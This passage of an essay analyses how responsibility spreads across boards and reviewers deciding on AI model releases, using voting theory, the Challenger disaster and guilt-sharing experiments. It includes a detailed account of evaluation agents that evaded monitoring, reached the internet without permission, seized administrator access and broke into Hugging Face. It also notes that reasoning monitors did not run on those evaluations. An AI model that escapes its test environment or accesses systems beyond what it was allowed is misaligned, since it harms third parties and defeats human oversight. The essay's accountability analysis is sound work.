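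If the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible in this sense. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused, and neither officer could have guaranteed one without the other. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap. The conclusion is hard to accept if a President decides not to respond to an attack, and they acknowledge that the President would be responsible in a different sense, for having seen to it that no strike took place. When several people hold vetoes over a model's release and decide at the same time, all of them are responsible if it is released, but the same gap appears if it is held back.

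When a proposal needs several approvals in sequence, the last person to decide has the weakest excuse for refusing it. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao describe the American colonies in which a bill needed the consent of the assembly, then the governor, then the English king. If the assembly and governor had approved a bill and the king refused, he was responsible for its failure, because his consent would have made it law. An assembly that rejected a bill could say that the governor or the king might have blocked it anyway.

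Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whatever course the decision takes, one person can at some point settle it either way. That person need not be elected and can differ from case to case. The proof assumes that the choice is between yes and no and that everyone knows which steps others have already taken. Under similar assumptions, and with people acting one after another, they also show that only an elected dictatorship can prevent two people from being responsible for the same outcome. If only two people take part, one of them must be a plain dictator.

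In one example from the literature, a dean who could decide a question alone hands it to a committee of three, which decides by secret majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either answer, but the dean could have, and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. A chief executive with full power over releases who passes an awkward decision about one to a committee is in the same position.

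These theorems show that a company cannot give several people real vetoes and also ensure that exactly one person had the power to determine each outcome. Naumov and Tao consider shared responsibility undesirable because it can start a "circle of blame", but it is much better for five people to be able to prevent a dangerous release than for no one to be able to. The theorems concern power over a decision rather than answerability for it, so a company can still require one person to explain a decision that several others could have stopped.

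### Voids and fragmented responsibility

Most directors cannot stop a release alone, and a test that excused all of them would be too lenient. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set three conditions that are easier to meet:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's conduct contributed to the outcome. It does so if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to bring the outcome about.
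- The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute.

A director who votes yes in a 7–0 decision meets all three conditions. The vote contributed to the result because, with three others, it forms a majority of four that would fail without it. The director could also have voted no. That is enough to meet the third condition, even if the release would have gone ahead anyway, because the condition requires only that the director could have avoided contributing, not that the director could have changed the result. On this view, a straightforward vote for or against a release does not produce a responsibility void, and directors are not excused because their own votes made no difference.

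Voids can still arise when nobody has a better option. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. Each goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because going to the other place would have been no more likely to succeed. Braham and van Hees also describe voids that come from mistaken beliefs, in which each person reasonably but wrongly believes that their own choice cannot affect the outcome. They consider these rare in committees. An executive might create a similar situation by telling each director separately that the others have all made up their minds, though the executive would then be responsible.

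Fragmentation is a different problem, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees use the example of a hiring committee, but it also fits a decision about releasing an AI model. Suppose three directors choose between a full release, a limited release to vetted customers, and no release. Each option gets one vote, and the chair, who wants a full release, breaks the tie. The director who voted for a limited release is responsible for the model being released in some form, because a vote for no release would have prevented it. The director who voted for no release is not responsible for that, but is responsible for the failure of the limited release as a compromise. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

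Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with no dictator cannot rule out both voids and fragmentation. They would rather accept fragmentation, since voids could let culpable managers escape responsibility after a corporate disaster. But they think fragmentation can also do harm, because it can cause disputes about who bears more responsibility and make people responsible for the results they least wanted. They argue that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory there, because a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. A director who insists on stopping a release, and so defeats a compromise that would otherwise have passed, could be held responsible in a similar way.

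The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a choice between only releasing and not releasing, although real decisions usually include a limited or delayed release. It also shows only that some combination of votes will produce a void or fragmentation, not that this will happen often. Under the theorem, almost any feature of an outcome counts as relevant, however trivial. Its modest practical lesson is that an inquiry should ask each director about the part of the decision that their vote affected.

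### Directors who oppose the decision their votes produce

Pettit's main example of a void is the discursive dilemma, which he and Christian List used to argue that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. It arises when a group votes on the reasons for a decision instead of the decision itself. Suppose a company permits a release only if the risk is below a set threshold and the safeguards are adequate. Three directors vote on the two questions separately.

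| | Is the risk below the threshold? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Does this director favour release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Both conditions pass, so the company releases the model. Yet two of the three directors think it should not, and they can truthfully say so afterwards.

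Director A favoured the release, so this version leaves at least one person to blame, but a vote on three questions can leave no one. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, recounts Pettit's case of an employee-owned firm where a committee of three must decide whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on at least one issue and therefore opposes the cut, but every issue passes and the firm imposes it. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible.

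Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have voted strategically. Director B believed that the risk was below the threshold but could have voted no on that question too, and the release would have failed. Chockler and Halpern's measure also holds the directors responsible. Both questions passed 2–1, so every yes vote was pivotal and all three directors have a degree of responsibility of 1. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) confirms formally that the dilemma produces no responsibility void if members may vote untruthfully.

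This is a weak reply when the questions are about safety. Some tactical voting may be normal in a hiring committee, but a director who reports that a risk is above the threshold while believing the opposite has falsified a finding that engineers, regulators and later boards may rely on. If honesty is a duty here, Director B had no acceptable way to stop the release by voting on these two questions, and Pettit's void is a real possibility. But companies can easily remove it by holding a final vote on the release itself. Directors B and C could then answer both questions honestly and still vote no, so they would lose their excuse if they let the release pass.

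The form of the rule also affects which mistake is likely. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, either a capability below High or sufficient safeguards can be enough for a release. Suppose one of three members thinks only the first condition holds, another thinks only the second does, and the third thinks neither does. Two of the three favour release, but if they vote on each condition separately, both fail 2–1 and the model is not released. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group votes this way.

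Duijf and Van De Putte also found procedures that create voids even when members may vote untruthfully. In their example, three experts advise on a farming policy. The government will adopt it only if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a surplus exactly when society needs one. All three experts answer that the policy would produce a surplus and that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects it. None of them is responsible for the rejection, because no other set of answers an expert could have given would have been a consistently better way to avoid it. Whether answering "yes" on the surplus helps or hurts the policy depends on the majority's answer about need.

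They prove that such a void cannot occur if a yes on a given question always counts in the same direction. Release rules mostly have this property, since better safeguards count in favour of a release and more dangerous capabilities count against it. Their proof does not cover rules that require unanimity on a question, so it does not apply when individual members hold vetoes. Still, such voids are probably rare in decisions about models.

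### Holding the company itself responsible

Pettit thinks a group should be held responsible when its members have good excuses. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he says an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of its options, and can choose in light of those values. He argues that organised groups such as businesses, universities and churches routinely meet all three conditions. An AI company can test a model, weigh the danger against the benefit, and decide through its own procedures not to release it.

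Pettit argues for blaming the company even when people inside it are also to blame, because members may have excuses that the company lacks. Director B, for example, can say that honest answers to two questions led to a release that B opposed. The company does not have this excuse, because it chose to decide by adding up answers to separate questions. Pettit also warns that if groups were exempt from blame, people could arrange for a group to act and for nobody to be held responsible.

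An older dispute about what groups are lies behind this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individualists hold that facts about individual people can in principle explain everything a group does, while holists think that some groups act in ways that do not reduce to their members' acts. The philosopher Peter French distinguished a loose collection of people, such as a mob, from a "conglomerate", which has procedures for making decisions and admitting members and keeps its identity as members come and go. French thought a conglomerate could bear moral responsibility that does not pass to its members individually. A frontier AI company is clearly a conglomerate in this sense.

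*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's view that corporations can be morally responsible but denies that anyone should hold them responsible. It argues that doing so achieves nothing useful that other means could not, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. The practical objection has some force. A regulator can order a company to change its release procedure, and a court can make it compensate the hospitals in the earlier example, without anyone deciding whether the company is morally guilty. But this does not show that moral criticism of a company is pointless, because customers, staff and investors have to decide whether to trust the company as a whole, often long before a court or regulator acts.

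Punishing a group also harms members who did nothing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of US Navy ships where officers cancel the whole crew's shore leave because a few sailors misbehaved. This harms morale and usually fails to achieve its purpose. A large fine on an AI company would likewise hurt employees who had objected to the release. This is a reason to choose penalties carefully, but not a decisive reason to reject them, since punishing an individual often harms a blameless family too.

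The more serious worry is that Pettit stops looking for responsible individuals too soon. People designed the procedure that trapped Director B, and others may have known of its defects and left it alone. An executive who had seen the same procedure produce an unwanted release the year before could be responsible for the second one without having voted on it. Sometimes no individual will be responsible, because a procedure may fail in a way that nobody could have foreseen. When an individual is responsible, the company is responsible too.

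### Whether there is a fixed amount to share

Zimmerman's boulder example counts against the idea, suggested by words like "sharing" and "diluting", that responsibility is a fixed quantity and each person has less of it as more people join in. Chockler and Halpern's measure does not fit this idea either, because the total depends on the voting rule. When all five committee members vote yes, their degrees of responsibility add up to 1 if one yes is enough, to 5/3 under majority rule, and to 5 under unanimity, where each member has the maximum degree of 1.

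But the measure lowers a person's degree of responsibility when unnecessary supporters join in, which makes it hard to defend as a measure of guilt. Suppose either of two executives can authorise a release alone. If both sign, each has degree 1/2, but if only one signs, that executive has degree 1 for doing the same thing with the same knowledge. A director in a 4–3 majority could likewise halve their own degree by persuading one opponent to switch sides, although that would, if anything, make them more guilty.

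Some philosophers would rank the cases the other way round. They would say that an executive whose signature was enough by itself fully caused the release, whoever else signed, but that if the release required the consent of five people, each caused only part of it. The first ranking measures how much a person could have changed and the second measures how much of the result that person's act produced, but neither settles how much blame the person deserves.

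For a company choosing its voting rules, each voter's power to change the outcome is more useful to measure, because it shows who could have prevented a bad release. Having less of that power should not reduce a voter's blame. Five directors who knowingly approve a reckless release can each be fully to blame for it, because moral responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among them. Compensation is a fixed total, since the hospitals in the example lost a definite amount, and the more one party pays, the less the others owe.

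## How warnings fail to reach the people who decide

A director whose vote decided the outcome may still have a good excuse if nobody told the board about the danger. People are normally blamed only for risks they knew about or should have known about, so an organisation that divides knowledge among many people also gives each of them an excuse.

In the hospital example, the engineering manager knows that two of the four filters are missing but may not know why the safety group wanted them. The safety group knows why all four matter but has not heard that two are missing. The committee, which has the power to stop the release, knows neither fact. Together they know enough to see that the release is dangerous, yet each can truthfully claim not to have known. Adding another reviewer would not help much if that reviewer also saw only part of the information.

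Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who should have known. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not kept up with his medical journals. He thinks he is helping when he sets the oxygen level. If he deserves blame, it is for his earlier failure to read. An inquiry into a bad decision often has to look for a similar earlier point, when someone could have found out about the danger or arranged for others to tell them.

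### Four ways to lose a warning

A decision-maker may not know about a danger because nobody noticed the warning sign, someone noticed it but did not understand it, someone understood it but did not report it upward, or the decision-maker chose not to ask. The executive or director does not hear about the danger in any of these cases, but an investigator should question different people in each.

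Everyone has an excuse for missing a danger that no reasonable test would have revealed. But if the company switched off a monitoring system or never installed one, somebody made that choice and should be able to justify it.

People who see a warning sign but don't understand it usually have a decent excuse, especially if they are junior or trained in a different field. A security engineer reading an alert may see a hole to patch, where a researcher who studies model behaviour would see a model that has learned to get around its limits. Some of the responsibility then falls on whoever decided that only security engineers would read the alert.

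Someone who understands the danger and keeps quiet cannot plead ignorance, but they may have another excuse, such as a well-founded fear of losing their job or a sincere belief that a colleague had already reported the problem. Managers who made it risky to speak share the blame for the silence.

Thompson's test does not excuse a superior who is ignorant because they chose not to ask. Such deliberate ignorance is hard to prove, though, because there is no record of a question that nobody asked. An executive who lets staff know that bad news is unwelcome can stay ignorant for years without ever refusing to hear a particular warning.

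### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face break-in

More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the platform's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. But people at OpenAI decided to run, continue and restart the tests. The table follows OpenAI's account in its technical report of August 26.

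| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they judged or decided | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody stopped the runs | Which team it was, and whom it told |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required" | Who received the advice, and who decided to continue |
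| July 5–6 | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and made repairs | Why leaders had not learned of the earlier signs |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI restarted the evaluations | Who approved the restart |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | – |
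| July 19–20 | After a further alert, staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were the attacker | Responders stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face | When executives and directors first heard |
| July 21 | – | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly | – |
| July 23–29 | Staff found one more copy of the research model family still running | OpenAI shut down the research models and stopped further training | – |

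The people who made the May observation seem not to have understood what they saw. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the UN panel's brief, write that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the same episode as warning signs that OpenAI ignored. That goes further than the evidence, because people can ignore a warning only after recognising it as one. Still, the team did see agents reach the internet without permission, and a company has reason to want that reported even if it can't explain the agents' behaviour.

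The June advice is harder to assess. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised", whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they determined that the evaluation did not need to stop. If they only advised, someone else chose to continue and should explain why. If they decided, the company had left a serious judgement to whoever happened to be on call. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons either, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Signs of hacking may have looked normal to the staff because the evaluation measured hacking ability.

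The clearest case of divided knowledge came on July 5, when, according to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders, apparently in the same part of the organisation as those leaders, had found the message board on June 27. It is not public whether the responders thought the discovery too minor to report or reported it to someone who did not pass it on.

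The leaders knew on July 7 that agents had taken over an internal service. They had fixed the weakness they knew about and may have thought that was enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concedes that the company at first understood it "primarily as a security issue". A security team can reasonably restart a service after fixing a weakness, but the fix gives much less assurance if the agents are inclined to look for another one. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

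Nobody at OpenAI seems to have seen what was happening from July 8 until July 19, partly because of where the company chose to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the programs it uses to check models' written reasoning for misconduct did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement and took another four days to connect it with its own tests.

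There is also evidence that one warning reached top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article of September 29, which reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees were anonymous, but the Times had seen the messages. If the account is right, those executives had been told about the problem. They could argue that the warning was general and did not mention the events of May or June, but it concerned the same monitoring whose absence left OpenAI unaware of what was happening in July.

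### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

The public does not know when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, first heard about the problem. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a July 24 statement in which OpenAI promised a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee was therefore involved, at least formally, within three days of the public disclosure. OpenAI's technical report states that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they had established the problem's scope, and that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance. It gives no date on which anyone briefed the committee.

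Not For Private Gain asked in September how OpenAI kept the committee informed as incidents emerged and what the committee did in response. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so there was probably something to report well before July. The most important question is whether the committee knew about the agents' administrator access before the restart on July 7. If its members knew and didn't object, they have to explain why, and if nobody told them, they have to explain why they had not insisted on hearing about such things.

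The committee may not have heard about the break-in because the research model behind most of it was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A committee that sees models shortly before launch could do that job conscientiously and never learn that an internal prototype had got out of its test environment. Staff may also lack a clear rule for when to report an internal test to the committee.

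OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the period from July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period leaves out the May observation, the June advice and the July 5 response. According to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, METR's report also did not assess how well OpenAI had investigated. Most of what the public knows about who knew what therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

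By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California, had opened inquiries, but none had published an answer about the committee. Investigators who can demand emails and minutes could still establish whom the on-call staff advised and who approved the restart.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers around the start of October may make future warnings rarer. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.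 The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but either way, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about sending unwelcome reports upward.

### The Challenger launch

Engineers' warning against launching the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986 never reached the NASA officials who made the final decision. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecast was far colder, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed approval. A joint failed during the launch, and all seven crew members died.

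The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also criticised managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for tending to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally.

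Thiokol's engineers, unlike the OpenAI team in May, understood the danger and argued their case, but managers who had heard the argument failed to pass it on. Stanley Reinartz, a senior Marshall manager, told the commission that he had seen no clear requirement to take the dispute to the next level, because the people responsible had resolved it. OpenAI's on-call staff also appear to have treated the June alert as settled. Once people consider a problem solved, they easily conclude that nobody above them needs to hear about it, so if they are wrong, the people who might correct the mistake don't find out.

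Challenger also shows a limit of the "go" or "no-go" poll that Rosenbacke and colleagues admire, since an objection counts only if it reaches someone who takes part in the poll. NASA's top officials consented to the launch without knowing there had been an argument about it.

The House Committee on Science and Technology did not accept that poor communication was the main problem. Its 1986 report blamed years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had failed to fix a joint they knew was faulty. The Rogers Commission itself found that a briefing to NASA headquarters in August 1985 had contained enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. Officials who knew nothing of the final evening's dispute could therefore still have known about the faulty joint. Similarly, the emails that the New York Times described suggest that OpenAI's executives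 had heard that monitoring was inadequate, even if they had not heard about the message board.

### When ignorance is itself a fault

Ignorance excuses junior staff more readily than leaders, because leaders largely control what information reaches them. An on-call engineer has to work with the alerts and instructions the company provides, but executives and directors can decide which events staff must report, to whom and how fast. If they never make such rules, their ignorance is a predictable result of their own failure to act. They are at fault in the same way as a doctor who doesn't read medical journals, but they are also responsible for making sure that the reports they need get written.

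A sensible duty for directors is to set thresholds for reporting, check now and then that reports arrive, and ask questions when none do. They should not have to read every alert, because a company that runs thousands of tests would bury them in false alarms and make the serious warnings even harder to find. Directors who have met this duty have a good excuse if an employee breaks a clear rule and hides a problem, but those who have not cannot excuse themselves by saying that no warning reached them. Company law imposes a version of this duty, though courts enforce it less strictly than morality might require.

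It is easy to apply this standard unfairly in hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges that, with "the benefit of hindsight", some early signs should have triggered an earlier response. A fairer test is whether a careful person who knew nothing of the later break-in would have wanted a report. Reasonable people could disagree about how far up the May observation should have gone. By July 5, however, the company's own agents had administrator access to a service they were meant only to use. It is hard to think of a good reason for restarting the tests without first asking whether anyone had seen anything similar. Under Thompson's standard, leaders can be negligent even if they could not foresee which weakness the agents would exploit next, and pressure to finish tests in time for a release made another failure more likely.

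Some critics think that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" helps companies plead ignorance, because it makes an incident sound unforeseeable. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that investigators who start with the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the UN panel of shifting blame from the people who built and deployed the system to the model.

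The charge against the panel is somewhat unfair. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that agents may learn to conceal what they do. If they do, companies will more often be able to say truthfully that nobody saw the sign, but they will also have been warned to look harder. Concealment is a poor excuse for the restart in this incident, because staff had seen signs in May, June and early July.

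OpenAI has in effect admitted that its reporting line was inadequate by promising clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The published outline does not specify when someone must inform the Safety and Security Committee, so a similar warning could now stop a test and still not reach the directors who oversee the company's safety.

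## How sharing a decision changes the way people vote and check

Even if a warning reaches everyone who could stop a release, the release may still go ahead, because people behave differently when they share a decision. They may approve something they would have refused alone, or check it less carefully because a colleague is checking it too. Economists and psychologists have found evidence of both in experiments. How much this weakens a company's protection depends partly on its voting rule and partly on how its reviewers work.

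### When one yes is enough to do harm

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying by gas. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what anyone else had chosen. Each person who chose the money received €10, but if even one member did, all eight of the group's mice died. Of the people in these groups, 58.6% took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

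Every group lost its mice, almost entirely because any one of the eight members could have them killed. Even if group members had been no more willing to kill than people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or less than 1%. Letting any one of eight people cause a harm is therefore dangerous even if sharing the decision changes nobody's behaviour.

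The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven would all refuse. Those who thought it unlikely were much more willing to take the money, presumably because they saw little point in giving up €10 for mice that would die anyway. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, similarly said that the company would have replaced him if he had refused, though he added that this didn't excuse him. Anthropic's marginal-risk argument, that other developers would create most of the danger anyway, is similar. Still, about 18% of the participants who were certain that their refusal would save no mice refused anyway.

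Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed everyone's donation, 58.3% did. After the groups learned that their donation was lost and chose again, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone. When group members instead chose one after another and could see earlier choices, about 95% of those who found the donation already lost kept the money.

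This rule is the reverse of a veto, because a single yes was enough to cause the harm. The experiment is closer to a company where any one of several executives can authorise a release, or to an industry where any one of several developers can release a dangerous model. It also resembles shared vetoes when refusing causes the harm. If five reviewers can each block an urgent security fix, one refusal is enough to leave customers exposed, and each reviewer who doesn't want to be blamed for approving it can assume that someone else will refuse.

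Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) point out in *Moral transgressions by groups* that people in these groups may have expected to do less harm, so it is not clear that they felt less guilty. Choosing the money in a group kills eight mice if everyone else refuses it and no additional mice otherwise. A participant who thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that everyone else will refuse therefore expects to kill one mouse on average, the same as someone deciding alone. The median participant put that chance at about 10%, so more than half of them had reason to think their choice mattered less than it would have alone.

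### What happens when a harmful choice needs more votes

Feess and colleagues kept the group size fixed and varied the number of yes votes required. They recruited 4,680 people online in early 2020 and put them in groups of three. Each group could take $1.50 set aside for Make-A-Wish, a charity for critically ill children, and split it equally. Doing so required one, two or three yes votes, depending on the group. When it required three, every member had a veto.

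When all three members voted at the same time, 67% voted yes if one yes was enough, 73% if two were needed and 79% if all three were. Only the difference between 67% and 79% was statistically significant. The increase does not prove that people felt less guilty, because some may have been free-riding. A person who wants the 50 cents but not the guilt can vote no and hope that the others vote yes. This works best when one yes is enough and cannot work when the vote must be unanimous.

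The researchers removed this possibility in a second version. Two members voted as before, while the third stated in advance how they would vote if neither, one or both of the others voted yes. The researchers then counted only the third member's answer for the case in which that vote would decide the outcome. Under every rule, the third member knew that voting yes would get the group the money and voting no would not, so they could not gain by leaving the yes votes to others. Yet the share voting yes rose even more steeply, from 49% to 63% to 78%.

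Feess and colleagues attribute this rise to guilt sharing, in which people feel less guilt about a harmful choice when others join in making it. The result counts against the idea that a veto will make its holder feel responsible. When three people must all agree, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them the maximum degree of responsibility for a decision they approve, yet people in this position were the most willing to take the charity's money.

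A pivotal voter might feel less guilty under unanimity for at least two reasons. The other two members could each have stopped the group from taking the money, so the voter shares responsibility with them. They have also both said yes, and the voter may not want to go against them. To separate these motives, Feess and colleagues replaced the other two members' votes with random ones. The pivotal voter still knew what the other members wanted, and all three still shared any money, but the other two no longer had any power over the decision.

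| What the voter faced | One yes required | Two required | Three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote at once | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Own vote is pivotal | 49% | 63% | 78% |
| Own vote is pivotal, and the voter knows how participants in general had voted | 51% | 63% | 78% |
| Own vote is pivotal, but random votes replace those of the other members | 50% | 57% | 67% |

Telling voters how participants in general had voted made almost no difference (third row). This rules out another explanation, that voters treat their partners' choices as a clue to what most people consider acceptable. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of sharing responsibility. Under unanimity, 78% voted yes when the other members could have stopped the decision and 67% when they could not. The gap under majority rule was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

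About half of the original rise, or slightly more, remained when the others had no power, which Feess and colleagues attribute to a wish for consensus. Under any given rule, voters were 14 to 23 percentage points more likely to say yes if both other members favoured taking the money than if neither did, even though those opinions had no effect on the outcome. Once the researchers held the others' opinions constant, the number of votes required made no significant difference.

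Much of the problem would therefore remain even if colleagues lost their vetoes. Feess and coauthors note that the random-vote version resembles a group in which one person collects the others' opinions and then decides. The Governor-General had roughly this role in the Indian councils that Mill admired, and he may have found it easier to approve a bad proposal when every councillor supported it.

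### Whether vetoes still protect

Requiring more yes votes makes each person more willing to vote yes, but also makes it harder to get enough yes votes. Researchers can use the simultaneous votes to estimate which effect is stronger, if they assume that members vote independently.

| Yes votes required | Members voting yes | Groups that take the money | Groups that would take it if 67% voted yes under every rule |
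|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 96% | 96% |
| Two (majority) | 73% | 82% | 75% |
| Three (a veto for each) | 79% | 49% | 30% |

Giving every member a veto protects the charity's money in about half of the groups, compared with 4% when one yes is enough. But vetoes would have protected it in 70% of groups if people had voted as they did when one yes was enough, so the change in behaviour removes more than a quarter of the protection. Part of that loss occurs because members can no longer free-ride, rather than because they share guilt. For unanimity to do as badly as majority rule, about 94% of members would have to vote yes.

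The assumption that people decide independently is fair for strangers who cannot talk to each other but doubtful for a board. If three directors always vote the same way, their three vetoes block no more decisions than one would.

An earlier experiment found that giving each member of a pair a veto can backfire. In *The impact of voting rules and communication in groups* (2018), 186 volunteers from a German business school's participant pool decided, alone or in pairs, whether to take money meant for a children's charity. In some pairs each member held a veto. In the others a coin toss settled a split vote, which the paper calls majority rule. Participants voted to take the money 78.5% of the time when each held a veto and 50.5% of the time under the coin-toss rule. This difference more than offset the protection the vetoes gave the charity. According to the paper, the expected share of cases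 in which the pair took the money was 73.7% with vetoes and 56.9% with the coin toss. People who decided alone took the money 57% of the time, so two vetoes did not clearly protect the charity better than a single decider.

The paper's totals do not match its votes. If a coin toss settles every split, the expected share of pairs taking the money must equal the share of yes votes, which is about 50%. The same calculation gives about 68% for the pairs with vetoes. Vetoes still do worse, but the later experiment deserves more weight because it had about 25 times as many participants, its researchers registered their plan in advance, and it used a real majority rule. A coin toss protects the charity unusually well, because one no vote saves the money half of the time even when the other person votes yes. The safest reading of the two experiments is that vetoes usually block more harm than majority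 rule, but a strong enough shift in behaviour can reverse this.

### How far this applies to directors

Researchers assigned people to voting rules at random, so these experiments show that a rule by itself can change how people vote, but not how much it would change a director's vote. Feess and colleagues' participants spent about four minutes on the task, earned $1.14 on average, and never met. They had no reputation to protect and no legal duty to anyone.

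Some of these differences suggest that directors would behave better. In the German experiment, participants voted to take the largest sum, €5 each, 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the two smaller sums. The voting rule made the least difference when the sum was largest. People may therefore rely less on their partners' consent when more is at stake, although €5 is a trivial amount. Directors are also less able to avoid personal responsibility when the minutes record how each of them voted.

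Other differences suggest the opposite. Directors work together for years and often owe their seats to the same people, so they may want consensus more than strangers do. They also talk before they vote. After a three-minute online chat, pairs under the coin-toss rule voted the same way 83% of the time, compared with 48% without a chat. The chat also narrowed the gap between the two rules, perhaps because it is harder to blame a partner's silence after discussing the choice. Experience may not help, since Falk and colleagues' groups became more selfish the second time.

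The most important difference is that everyone in these experiments knew which choice was selfish, whereas directors often disagree honestly about whether a release is dangerous. A director who follows two colleagues may have learned something from them. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a director who privately thinks a release is wrong and is deciding whether to say so. Such a director would probably find it easier to stay quiet when others have agreed and could have objected themselves, but the experiments' percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

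### When several people check the same work

Companies add reviewers because even a well-intentioned reviewer can miss a fault. If one reviewer catches 80% of faults, 20% get through. Three reviewers who each catch 80%, and whose mistakes are independent, let only 0.8% through. But if each of them relaxes and catches only 40%, 21.6% get through, slightly more than with one careful reviewer. Each reviewer's catch rate has to fall by about half before three do worse than one, so three reviewers who relax only a little would still let far fewer faults through.

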